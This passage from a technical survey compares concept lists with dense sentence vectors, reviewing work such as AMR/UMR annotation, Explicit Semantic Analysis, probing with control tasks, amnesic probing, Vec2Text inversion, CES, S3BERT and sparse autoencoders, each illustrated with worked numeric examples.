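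High agreement between annotators shows that the labels are reproducible, meaning that the written rules determine most of the list rather than one annotator's taste. This matters for any concept list that people are supposed to check. But agreement concerns only the description of the text, so it cannot show that a model uses "thank-01" or "ARG0" to reach its output. Researchers can try to connect the description to the model, for instance by training an encoder on comparisons of AMR graphs, as was done for S3BERT, but they then have to test the encoder itself.

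### Lists of topics

Some concept lists leave out roles and record only what a text is about. In Explicit Semantic Analysis, which Gabrilovich and Markovitch introduced in 2007, each concept is a Wikipedia article, named by the article's title. A program scores every word against every article, giving a high score if the word is common in that article and rare in the others. It then adds up the scores of the words in a text, weighting each word by its importance, to get a vector with one entry per article. To compare two texts, it takes the cosine of their vectors.

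Suppose "nurse" scores 0.8 for the article "Nursing" and 0.3 for "Hospital", "doctor" scores 0.7 for "Physician" and 0.4 for "Hospital", and "thank" scores close to zero for every article. With equal weights, sentence A becomes Nursing 0.8, Physician 0.7, Hospital 0.7. Anyone can read this list, and no annotator had to write it. But sentence B gets the same list because adding up scores ignores word order.

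In 2007, Gabrilovich and Markovitch compared similarity scores computed from readable concept lists with people's ratings. Agreement between annotators isn't the relevant test here, because a program always gives the same text the same list. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.75 for pairs of words and 0.72 for pairs of short texts, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for latent semantic analysis, an early method of making dense vectors. These results support the overall similarity scores, but people did not check whether each article on a list suited the text.

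The main weakness of such lists is sparsity. Nearly all of the hundreds of thousands of possible entries are zero or close to it, so the lists for two short texts on the same subject may barely overlap. If "The surgeon operated" gets only the articles "Surgery" and "Anaesthesia", its cosine with sentence A is 0, even though both sentences are about medicine. The program could keep thousands of weak scores for each text so that some overlap, but a list that long would be hard to read. It could also count related articles as partial matches, but it would need a separate way to measure how closely two articles are related.

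Bag-of-Concepts, which Sahlgren and Cöster proposed in 2004, avoids sparsity by representing a text as a dense vector, the weighted sum of its words' vectors. Their program computes each word's vector from the contexts in which the word appears. They call these dense word vectors concepts, but, like the "concepts" in Meta's Large Concept Model, the vectors have no names. When they used the vectors to sort news stories into categories, the method worked better than word counts for some categories, and combining the two representations improved the results.

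### Choosing the inventory

The designer of a concept list has to decide how fine its distinctions should be. A list that separates the senses of "find" records more information than a list that merges them, but gives annotators more chances to disagree. A list whose only concept was "text" would produce perfect agreement, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish one text from another. An agreement score therefore means little unless the reader knows what distinctions the list makes.

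One solution is to allow several levels of detail. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) explains that UMR annotators can choose coarser or finer labels for categories such as number, aspect and time, depending on the language. This should prevent forced choices, but a program that compares the lists must then allow for a coarse label and a fine one both being correct. Another solution is to score more leniently. S²Match, a variant of Smatch, gives partial credit for concepts that are similar but not identical.

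People will also apply a fixed inventory to texts that its designers did not expect. Markle and colleagues tested an existing method that runs an AMR parser and converts the result to UMR. Its best Smatch score was 64.8 out of 100 on ordinary English sentences but 30.6 on dialogue and actions from the video game Minecraft. The AMR parsers had not learned to handle the game's speaker tags and coordinates, and the reference graphs contain specialised concepts such as "relative-to-builder".

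Training the parsers on UMR graphs raised the best score to 88.8, on a test set made up mostly of Minecraft sentences. The top-scoring parser still misread "Yes, even flowers have thorns", turning "even" into "even if" and dropping the verb "have". Some of its other errors are debatable. For example, it was marked wrong for recording a smiley that appeared in a line of dialogue, because the annotators had left the smiley out. Designers can also ask a language model to write the inventory, as some developers of question-based embeddings do. This makes the inventory easier to extend, but someone still has to decide what belongs on it.

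Even with a good inventory, two annotators can follow the rules and still read an ambiguous sentence differently. One way to handle this is to have annotators record their doubt along with the labels. *A Type-coherent, Expressive Representation as an Initial Step to Language Understanding*, which studies a different meaning notation, reports that annotators marked which of their annotations they were certain about. Among the three annotators who agreed best, agreement was 0.79 overall and 0.88 for the annotations marked certain.

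Parsers are worse at flagging their own doubtful cases. Kumar and colleagues had each parser produce several candidate graphs for a sentence and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. They measured how well this signal picked out the bad graphs, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best parser, SPRING, averaged only 0.265. Someone inspecting parsed concept lists would therefore get little warning about which ones to distrust.

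All of these problems recur in other languages. Linguists designed AMR for English, and Wein, Donatelli and colleagues (2022) had to write detailed new guidelines before they could annotate 486 Spanish sentences. UMR's designers planned for other languages from the start, and if a language has no catalogue of verb senses, annotators build one as they work. UMR 2.0 covers eight languages, but about 205,000 of its 210,000 graphs are in Czech or English.

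In some of these languages, annotators must also supply concepts that no word expresses. Zeman and Gamba found that 53% of the nodes in the Sanapaná data were not linked to any word, compared with 20% in English. Sanapaná speakers often leave out the subject, and storytellers switch between speaking characters without using a verb such as "said", so the annotators had to add many of these speech events. Two annotators could easily make different choices, but Zeman and Gamba note that no UMR data annotated independently by two people is publicly available.

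## Probing, inversion and minimal-pair experiments on dense vectors

Annotators and parsers work from words, which a dense vector doesn't contain, so researchers usually train a probe to find out whether the vector still holds the tense, the subject or the other concepts an annotator would list. A probe can combine all the numbers in the vector, even if superposition makes each one unreadable on its own.

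### Probing for tense

A tense probe needs a large set of sentences whose main verb somebody has already labelled past or present. A program runs each sentence through the encoder, whose weights stay frozen, and saves the resulting vector with its label. "The nurse thanked the doctor" becomes a vector marked "past", and "The nurse thanks the doctor" becomes a vector marked "present". The researchers then train a small classifier on most of these vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns one weight for each entry of the vector and a constant:

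score = w · v + b

A score above zero counts as "past", and any other score counts as "present". The researchers then test the probe on vectors from sentences that weren't used to train it. The probe receives only the vectors, not the words, so if it does much better than chance, the vectors must contain something that correlates with tense.

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski et al., 2018) introduced ten such tasks for sentence encoders. Two concern surface properties: the sentence's length, and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains. Five concern grammar: the depth of the parse tree, the sequence of top-level phrases, the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural. In the other three, the classifier has to detect whether two neighbouring words were swapped, a noun or verb was replaced,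 or two clauses were reversed.

Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, with equal numbers in every class. A parser supplied the grammatical labels. For tense, no target verb form appears in both the training and test sentences, so a probe can't succeed by memorising that "thanked" is past. The tense task has no future class, so sentence C, "The nurse will thank the doctor", could not have been included.

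The table shows percentage accuracy on three of the tasks. All four networks use the same recurrent architecture, which is now dated, and start from the same word vectors.

| Representation | Tense | Subject number | Swapped neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word counts | 77.7 | 68.9 | 49.5 |
| Average of fixed word vectors | 89.1 | 82.1 | 50.8 |
| Network with random weights | 89.2 | 85.8 | 70.6 |
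| Network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 86.7 | 80.7 | 65.1 |
| Network trained to translate into German | 90.5 | 90.9 | 72.1 |
| Network trained to write parse trees | 90.9 | 95.1 | 82.1 |
| Estimated upper bound | 85.0 | 88.0 | 98.0 |

Across all the architectures, trained encoders scored between 79.7% and 91.5% on tense. The upper bound of 85.0% is the share of the parser's labels that one of the researchers judged correct in a check of 200 test sentences. Many encoders beat this bound, but that does not mean they beat people. The estimate could easily be several points off because the sample was so small. Conneau and colleagues also suspect that the parse-tree network, which learned from the same parser, had picked up the parser's mistakes.

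Tense is a poor test of whether an encoder captures the structure of a sentence. An average of fixed word vectors ignores word order, yet it scores about as well as the trained networks. This is because the main verb's tense is also the majority tense in 95.2% of the test sentences, so a probe that detects the majority tense will nearly always be right without finding the main verb. It would fail on "The nurse who works nights and lives nearby thanked the doctor", where the main verb, "thanked", is in the past but the other two verbs are in the present.

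The same shortcut works for only 75.9% of the sentences in the subject-number task, which probably explains why the trained translation network beats the averaged word vectors by 8.8 points there but by only 1.4 on tense. On swapped words, averaging is no better than guessing.

A probe could read tense from the output of the network with random weights 89.2% of the time, even though that network had learned nothing about combining words into sentences. Its input word vectors already carried information about tense, and the random calculations did not destroy that information. A good probing score therefore doesn't show that training taught the encoder to represent tense.

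Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, avoided the redundancy by generating five-word sentences in which only one word reveals the answer. To test subject number, they used only past-tense verbs, since "betrayed" is the same after "lawyer" and "lawyers". They then probed each word's vector separately. In GPT, an early language model that reads from left to right, a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly from every later word, but not at all from the word before the subject. In BERT, a probe could read the subject's number from all the words, but could read gender from the other words only about 75% of the time. A sentence encoder that averages these token vectors may well keep the subject's number, but the experiment did not test averaging.

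Newer models give similar results. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) probed the internal vectors of language models, including an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and reports F1-scores above 90% for tense and aspect. The directions for tense and aspect were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02. But the probes scored this well even at the embedding layer, before later layers had processed the sentence, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the word forms themselves. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) looked for individual dimensions that track tense, negation and other properties in GPT-2 and MPNet, a network used in many sentence encoders, and reports a baseline accuracy of 99.25% for tense. This accuracy doesn't measure how a probe would handle a sentence whose verbs differ in tense.

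Probing scores also depend on choices unrelated to the encoder. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, rated seven encoders using four kinds of classifier and six training-set sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation between ratings from two training sizes was never below about 0.6 with one kind of classifier, but fell as low as 0.2 with another. The English results also did not hold for Turkish, Russian and Georgian. Claims that one encoder represents grammar better than another should therefore be tested with more than one probe.

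### Checking what the probe learned by itself

A powerful enough probe could learn a task mostly by itself, using the vector only to recognise words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They worked with parts of speech and with ELMo, an older encoder that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Nurse" might always count as an adverb and "thanked" as a plural noun. Since the labels have no linguistic basis, the probe has to memorise them word by word. The measure is

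selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real labels right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its accuracy on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units kept accuracy on the real labels at 97.2% and reduced accuracy on the random ones to 80.6%.

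Selectivity can also change which layer of a network seems to represent a concept best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate on real labels than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher simply because it makes words easier to identify.

The tense task of Conneau and colleagues partly guards against memorising, because the main verbs in the test sentences don't appear as main verbs in training. But the other verbs in a sentence may still be familiar, and they usually share the main verb's tense. It is reassuring that linear probes did nearly as well on this task as probes with a hidden layer, scoring 87.8% against 89.5% for the network trained to translate into French.

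*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come entirely from the probe. It tested a probe that other evidence showed to be highly selective, but the probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared. The objection seems right, since a vector that identifies the word "nurse" already supplies most of what a probe needs to look up the label assigned to "nurse". *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This measure reflects both how accurately a probe predicts a property and how hard the property is to extract.

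*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a stricter control on networks trained for small formal tasks, such as tracking nested brackets. It shuffled the labels between whole sequences, so a probe had no fixed label to memorise for each symbol. On one task, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, about chance, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. English sentences rarely allow such a clean comparison. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes only that low selectivity leaves researchers unable to tell whether a probe relied on the property itself or on something else.

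### Removing a concept from the vector

A selective probe shows that a concept is available in the vector, but the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept and measuring how the model's behaviour changed.

The arithmetic is simple for a single direction. In the earlier example, the past-tense direction was w = (0.6, 0.8) and the sentence vector was u = (1, 0), which gave a tense reading of 0.6. To erase the reading, a program subtracts that much of the tense direction from the vector:

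u′ = u − (w · u)w = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The new reading is 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0, so this probe can no longer detect tense. A second probe might still detect it along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training new probes and removing their directions until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs a concept.

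They applied this method to BERT's word vectors and then had BERT predict each word from what remained. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any large change to a vector may lower accuracy. In the setting shown here, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was high. All figures are percentages.

| Concept removed | Probe accuracy before removal (guessing) | Word prediction before | After removing the concept | After removing random directions |
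|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase far more accurately than guessing, but removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in its last. When they hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing the information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing the property harmed predictions, though six is a very small sample.

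A later replication casts doubt on the part-of-speech figure. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, needed 765 removals to erase detailed part of speech. BERT's vectors have only 768 entries, so little information of any kind remained. Word prediction accuracy dropped to 14.6%, but it dropped further, to 4.9%, after 765 random removals. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that part of speech mattered for word prediction. The result was the same for grammatical relations, such as subject and object.

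More careful removal methods gave a clearer result. Mean projection finds one direction to remove per label by comparing the average vector of words with that label to the average of all other words. It needed 45 directions for part of speech and lowered word prediction accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. LEACE, which mathematically guarantees that no linear probe can find the concept afterwards, lowered it to 71.0%. BERT seems to use part of speech, but removing it lowers accuracy by about 23 to 29 percentage points, not the 82 that Elazar and colleagues reported. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not recheck the result for phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

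All three removal methods target information that a linear probe can detect. If BERT also stores a concept nonlinearly, removal may leave that copy in place and make the concept look less important than it is.

### Recovering the text from its vector

A probe extracts one property chosen in advance. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to recover every word of a text from its vector. Their method, Vec2Text, uses two networks. The first turns the target vector into a rough guess at the text. A program then runs the guess through the original encoder to get its vector. The second network takes both vectors, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a corrected text. This becomes the next guess, and the cycle repeats. If the target were the vector of sentence A and the guess were sentence B, only the difference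 between their vectors would show that the roles were reversed.

Doing this requires a large set of texts with their vectors for training and the ability to run new texts through the encoder, but not access to its internals. The table gives results for GTR-base, an openly available encoder with 768 dimensions, and for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. "Search" means the program kept several candidate texts in each round and continued with the ones whose vectors were closest to the target.

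| Encoder and length of text | Method | Recovered exactly | Word overlap (F1, out of 100) | Average cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | First guess | 0% | 67 | 0.91 |
| | 50 corrections | 40.6% | 97 | 0.99 |
| | 50 corrections with search | 92.0% | 99 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI, about 32 tokens | 50 corrections with search | 60.9% | 96 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI, about 81 tokens | First guess | 0.6% | 54 | 0.95 |
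| | 50 corrections with search | 8.0% | 84 | 0.99 |

The 92% exact recovery rate is for short Wikipedia passages like those used in training, with many rounds of correction and a compute-intensive search. Exact recovery is much rarer for longer texts, though inversion still recovers most of the words.

Some of this success could come from the networks' knowledge of English rather than from the vector, since parts of a typical Wikipedia sentence are easy to guess. Morris and colleagues' results on clinical notes make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Other researchers had inserted fake names into these notes to replace the ones deleted for privacy, and the surrounding words give little clue to an invented surname. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names, although it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. Its mistakes could be tiny, as when it returned "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona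 Arntson".

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran Vec2Text with the original trained networks and confirmed its main results and its weakness on longer texts. They also tried it on leaked passwords such as "lamborghin1", and it recovered some of the hard ones even though passwords have little grammar or meaning to guide a guess.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested newer commercial encoders on texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind. Ignoring capitalization, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For Mistral's encoder, the rate was between 7.0% and 31.6%, depending on the kind of text. The tests allowed only five corrections and no search. Under those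 conditions, the rate for GTR-base, the encoder behind the 92% result, was only 6.0% to 14.8%, so the lower numbers do not mean that newer encoders hide text better.

The vectors' own contribution to these newer results is less clear. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the networks with shuffled vectors or with none, which would have shown how much the networks could guess. They point out that many health questions start with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have raised the score of 47.4%. When they had a language model reword the general instructions, recovery from OpenAI's encoder fell from 24.5% to 19.8%.

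Even so, a vector that nobody can read may still contain nearly every word of a short text. A concept list loses more of the text than the vector does. The structured list for sentence A includes a nurse, a doctor, thanking and the past tense, which would fit "Some nurses thanked a doctor" equally well. This loss might be welcome to someone storing medical records, since a list that leaves out names can't reveal them.

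Recovering a text from its vector doesn't make the vector interpretable. Inversion returns the sentence, which the person who encoded it already had, and it requires two more networks with over 200 million parameters each.

### Changing one thing in a sentence

Search programs do not decode vectors. They compare them, so it matters how much a given change in meaning alters the similarity score. A minimal-pair test measures this with two sentences that differ, as far as possible, in one respect only. Sentence A, "The nurse thanked the doctor", could be paired with each of these:

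| What changes | Second sentence |
|---|---|
| Roles | B: "The doctor thanked the nurse." |
| Tense | C: "The nurse will thank the doctor." |
| Negation | "The nurse did not thank the doctor." |
| Number | "The nurses thanked the doctor." |
| Wording only | "The physician received the nurse's thanks." |

The pair that differs only in wording is the control. An encoder that tracks meaning should place the paraphrase closer to A than the negated sentence is, although the negated sentence shares more words with A. An encoder that mostly tracks words will do the reverse, and will rate B closest because it has the same words as A. The order of the scores is more informative than any single score, because the same cosine can mean different things for different encoders. In the inversion experiments, OpenAI's encoder gave an average cosine of 0.95 to first guesses with a word overlap of 54, while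 GTR-base gave 0.91 to first guesses with a word overlap of 67.

*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) alters sentences and tracks how their similarity to the original changes. It notes that one altered word can matter more in a sentence of five words than in one of twenty, so it uses collections with different sentence lengths, in both Dutch and English.

Suppose an encoder averages fixed, orthogonal word vectors of equal length. If one word is replaced in a sentence of n different words, the cosine between the two versions is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five words and 0.95 for twenty. Adding a word, as negation usually does, gives √(n/(n + 1)), or about 0.91 and 0.98. A single "not" would therefore barely change the vector of a long sentence, even though it reverses the meaning. Real encoders adjust each word's vector to its context, so their sentence vectors could change more, and the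 test is meant to find out whether they do.

Minimal-pair experiments need more than one pair. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results from a single pair, such as "The child plays" and "The children play", may reflect something peculiar to those sentences rather than number in general. It uses collections of sentence pairs with distracting phrases and clauses, so that the noun nearest the verb need not be its subject. A test of similarity scores should also vary its nouns and verbs. For instance, swapping the nurse and the doctor would barely change the meaning if the verb were "met" instead of "thanked", because if the nurse met the doctor, then the doctor met the nurse.

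The inversion experiments give some indirect evidence of how encoders would do on matched pairs. For GTR-base, adding the search raised exact recovery from 40.6% to 92.0%, but the average cosine was 0.99 with and without it. For the longer texts from OpenAI's encoder, 92% of the reconstructions contained at least one error, and the average cosine was again 0.99. So a text can contain errors and still score almost as high as the original. But Vec2Text searches for texts that score high, so its errors are probably the ones the encoder is least sensitive to. The figures also don't distinguish a changed role or a missing "not" from a misspelt name, which only a direct test of matched pairs can do.

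The older probing results suggest that sentence encoders may have trouble with role swaps. Conneau and colleagues found that encoders that best preserved which words a sentence contains also tended to do better on every practical task tested. The network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did best on those tasks, but a probe detected swapped words less often in its vectors (65.1%) than in those of the same network with random weights (70.6%). If practical tasks depend more on which words a sentence contains than on their order, training for those tasks may produce encoders that give A and B nearly the same vector.

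A small drop in the score isn't always a fault. Conneau and colleagues observe that two sentences that differ only in the number of the object are very similar, and someone looking for reports of a nurse thanking a doctor would probably want to see one about two doctors. Someone checking whether the thanking has already happened would not want C in place of A, but the encoder gives a pair of sentences the same score for both purposes.

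### Information that is present, readable or used

If a probe fails to find a concept in a sentence vector, that is weak evidence that the concept is missing. Conneau and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. It was right only 17.5% of the time on vectors from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, compared with 88.8% for the same architecture with random weights. The autoencoder needs the words to reproduce the sentence, so its vector probably holds them in a form that the probe cannot easily read. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stores words in a complicated way.

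A concept can also be perfectly readable and still have little effect. For similarity search, the effect of one direction can be calculated exactly. Let w be a tense direction of length 1, and remove it from two sentence vectors u and v as before. Their dot product becomes

u′ · v′ = u · v − (w · u)(w · v)

so tense contributed exactly (w · u)(w · v), the product of the two tense readings. Suppose that all the vectors have length 1, and that every past-tense sentence has a reading of 0.1 and every present-tense sentence a reading of −0.1. A probe would then get the tense right every time. But a shared tense would add only 0.01 to the cosine of two sentences, and a difference in tense would subtract only 0.01. Other differences between the sentences could easily outweigh that, so the search results would hardly depend on tense.

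Experiments also suggest that search can do without most of the fine detail that lets Vec2Text recover a text's exact wording from its vector. Morris and colleagues added small random numbers to GTR-base's vectors and measured both search quality, averaged over 15 collections, and how well Vec2Text could rebuild the texts. At one noise level, search quality fell by about 2%, while the reconstruction score dropped to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues found that storing the vectors' numbers less precisely also made texts harder to recover while preserving search quality.

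## Decomposition experiments that turn existing vectors into named concepts

A probe tests for one concept that a researcher chose in advance. To get a whole concept list from a trained encoder, researchers have to translate the entire vector. Some start with a set of names and measure how well the vector matches each one. Others learn a new set of units from the vectors and name the units afterwards.

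### Comparing a vector with Wikipedia categories

An encoder can compute a vector for the name of a concept as easily as for a sentence. Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, use this to translate an encoder's vectors without changing the encoder. Their method, CES, runs the names of Wikipedia categories, such as "Public health", through the same encoder as the text. It then lists how similar the text's vector is to each category's vector:

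CES(v) = (sim(v, c₁), sim(v, c₂), …, sim(v, cₙ))

Here v is the vector of the text, c₁ to cₙ are the vectors of the n category names, and sim is a similarity score such as cosine.

Suppose the made-up encoder that gave sentence A the vector (2, 1, 2) gives "Health" the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), "Gratitude" (0, 1, 0) and "Sport" (−1, 0, 0). With cosine as the score, sentence A scores 0.93 for health, 0.33 for gratitude and −0.67 for sport. Sentence C, whose vector is (1, 2, 2), scores 0.73 for health, 0.67 for gratitude and −0.33 for sport. Every category gets a score, so in practice people look only at the highest few.

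Wikipedia's categories form a hierarchy, with 37 at the top level, 706 at the second and 3,467 at the third. To avoid listing thousands of categories, the program can start with the 37 at the top level and keep adding subcategories of whichever category scores highest on a sample of the texts. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the three highest-scoring categories were "Viruses", "Disease outbreaks" and "Virus taxonomy".

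Simhi and Markovitch first checked whether the category scores keep the information in the vectors. On seven collections of texts sorted by topic, they trained one nearest-neighbour classifier on the vectors and another on the scores. The two gave the same answer for 75% to 98% of the texts, and the one trained on scores was at most 8 percentage points less accurate.

This result is weak evidence that the names are accurate. The test used 768 categories for an encoder with 768 dimensions, and once the vectors have length 1, each score is a fixed weighted sum of the vector's entries. The scores could therefore keep all the information in the vector, whatever the categories were called. Simhi and Markovitch make a similar point with a thought experiment. If someone named each dimension after a random English word, the classifiers would agree perfectly and every name would be readable, but nobody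 would learn anything about the encoder.

They therefore tested the names alone by giving another encoder only the names of a text's three highest categories and having it choose between two topics. In 22 of 24 comparisons, its choices matched those of a classifier trained on the original vectors more often when the names came from CES than when they were assigned to individual dimensions. Each test set had at most 20 texts, so the individual scores are imprecise.

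Comparing encoders gives better evidence that the lists are faithful. For the text "FC Barcelona", the encoder SBERT produced "Government of Spain", "Spanish people" and "Catalan culture", while SRoBERTa produced "Teams", "Sport by city" and "Saints". This suggests that SBERT's vector has more to do with Spain than with football. The researchers checked this against SBERT's similarity scores, which put "FC Barcelona" closer to "politics in Spain" (0.57) than to "Miami Dolphins" (0.42). SRoBERTa's scores were in the reverse order (0.30 and 0.40).

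Category names can mislead. A person would take "Saints" to mean holy people, but the encoder may place the word near football because several teams have that name. CES can only be as accurate as the encoder's handling of these names. It is also limited to what Wikipedia has categories for, which is why Simhi and Markovitch left out tests of sentiment. A category list would capture tense, or who thanked whom, just as poorly.

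### Separate blocks for negation, quantity and roles

AMR graphs, which record who did what to whom, cover much of what a list of topics leaves out. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, used them to retrain a sentence encoder so that different parts of the vector handle different aspects of meaning. The resulting encoder, S3BERT, produces vectors of 384 numbers. Fifteen blocks of 16 numbers each represent aspects such as negation, quantity and semantic roles, and a residual block of 144 numbers represents everything else.

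To train it, the researchers ran a parser on 1.5 million pairs of sentences and scored how similar the two graphs in each pair were in each aspect. They then adjusted the encoder so that the cosine between two sentences' negation blocks, for example, would approach the negation score of their graphs. The training penalty for a pair is

(1/15) × Σₖ (Mₖ − βₖ cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ))²

where Mₖ is the graph score for aspect k, Fₖ and F′ₖ are the two sentences' blocks for that aspect, and βₖ is a learned scale. A second penalty keeps the overall cosine close to that of the original encoder. Parsing the training sentences took about three weeks, but the finished encoder needs no parser and compares 1,000 pairs in about a second.

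Opitz and colleagues illustrate the output with "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", which get an overall similarity of 0.76. The output also shows that the two sentences are very similar in their concepts, which raises the score, and dissimilar in quantity, which lowers it.

The overall score really is made up of these parts. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the dot products of their blocks, so

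cos(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ) + w_R cos(R, R′)

where R and R′ are the residual blocks. Each weight is the product of the two blocks' lengths divided by the product of the whole vectors' lengths. A reader who sees only the block similarities doesn't know these weights. "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese" have a negation similarity of −0.30, for instance, but their overall similarity is still 0.77, compared with 0.80 from the original encoder.

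Opitz and colleagues also point out that only the similarities between blocks are interpretable. A reader cannot tell that "The nurse did not thank the doctor" is negative from the 16 numbers in its negation block alone. The reader has to compare them with another sentence's block. S3BERT therefore explains comparisons between sentences but does not produce a concept list for a single sentence.

The table shows rank correlations, multiplied by 100, between block similarities and graph scores on 2,500 test pairs. For "best existing dimensions", a program chose the entries of the original vector that best tracked each aspect.

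| Aspect | Original encoder, whole vector | Original encoder, best existing dimensions | S3BERT block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 11.5 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Concepts | 76.7 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| Semantic roles | 48.3 | 44.9 | 60.8 |
| Named entities | −14.4 | −0.3 | 51.1 |
| Negation | −2.0 | 3.4 | 33.0 |

S3BERT captures quantity, named entities and negation much better than the original encoder, though it remains weak on negation. The original had no dimensions that tracked negation or quantity well, so S3BERT's blocks cannot explain why the original scored two sentences as it did.

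The blocks did not reduce accuracy. On one standard test, S3BERT's scores correlated with people's similarity ratings at 83.7, compared with 83.1 for the original encoder. When Opitz and Frank dropped the penalty that ties the new encoder to the old one, the correlation fell to 51.7. AMR alone evidently leaves out much of what people mean by similarity, and the residual block is meant to capture the rest.

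The residual block is also the main weakness of S3BERT as an explanation. On the same test, the similarity of the residual blocks correlated with the overall score at 99.3. Ranking the pairs by these 144 unnamed numbers alone would give almost the same order, so someone who reads only the 15 named scores would miss most of what determines the ranking.

Some of the published examples also test role swaps, which linguists had raised as a concern about dense vectors. The original encoder gave "A dog is teasing a monkey at the zoo" and "A monkey is teasing a dog at the zoo" a similarity of 0.99, although people rated them 0.63. S3BERT also gave 0.99, and its semantic role block, which should have caught the swap, gave 0.96. Results were similar for a pair of sentences in which recruits talk to an officer and an officer talks to recruits. Opitz and Frank chose these examples individually, so the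 scores don't give an error rate. But a reader who trusted the label "semantic roles" would conclude from the 0.96 that the dog and the monkey had the same roles in both sentences.

### Learning the units first

S3BERT covers only the aspects its designers chose. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of unnamed directions from the vectors themselves and represents each vector as a sum of a few of them. If encoders store concepts as overlapping directions, known as superposition, this method might separate them.

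Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, use a version that allows a fixed number k of active units:

z = TopK(ReLU(W(x − b)), k)

x′ = Wᵀz + b

Each row of W is the direction of one unit. The program subtracts a constant vector b from the sentence vector x and takes the dot product with every direction. ReLU sets negative results to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. This gives the sparse list z. The second line rebuilds the vector as x′ by adding up the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, with an extra penalty that helps revive units that never become active.

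Suppose a small autoencoder for the three-number vectors has learned four directions, with b = 0 and k = 2. For sentence A, x = (2, 1, 2), and the calculation runs as follows:

| Unit | Direction | Dot product with x | After ReLU | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

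The rebuilt vector is 2.8 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.68, 1, 2.24). Its squared distance from x is 0.16, less than 2% of x's squared length of 9.

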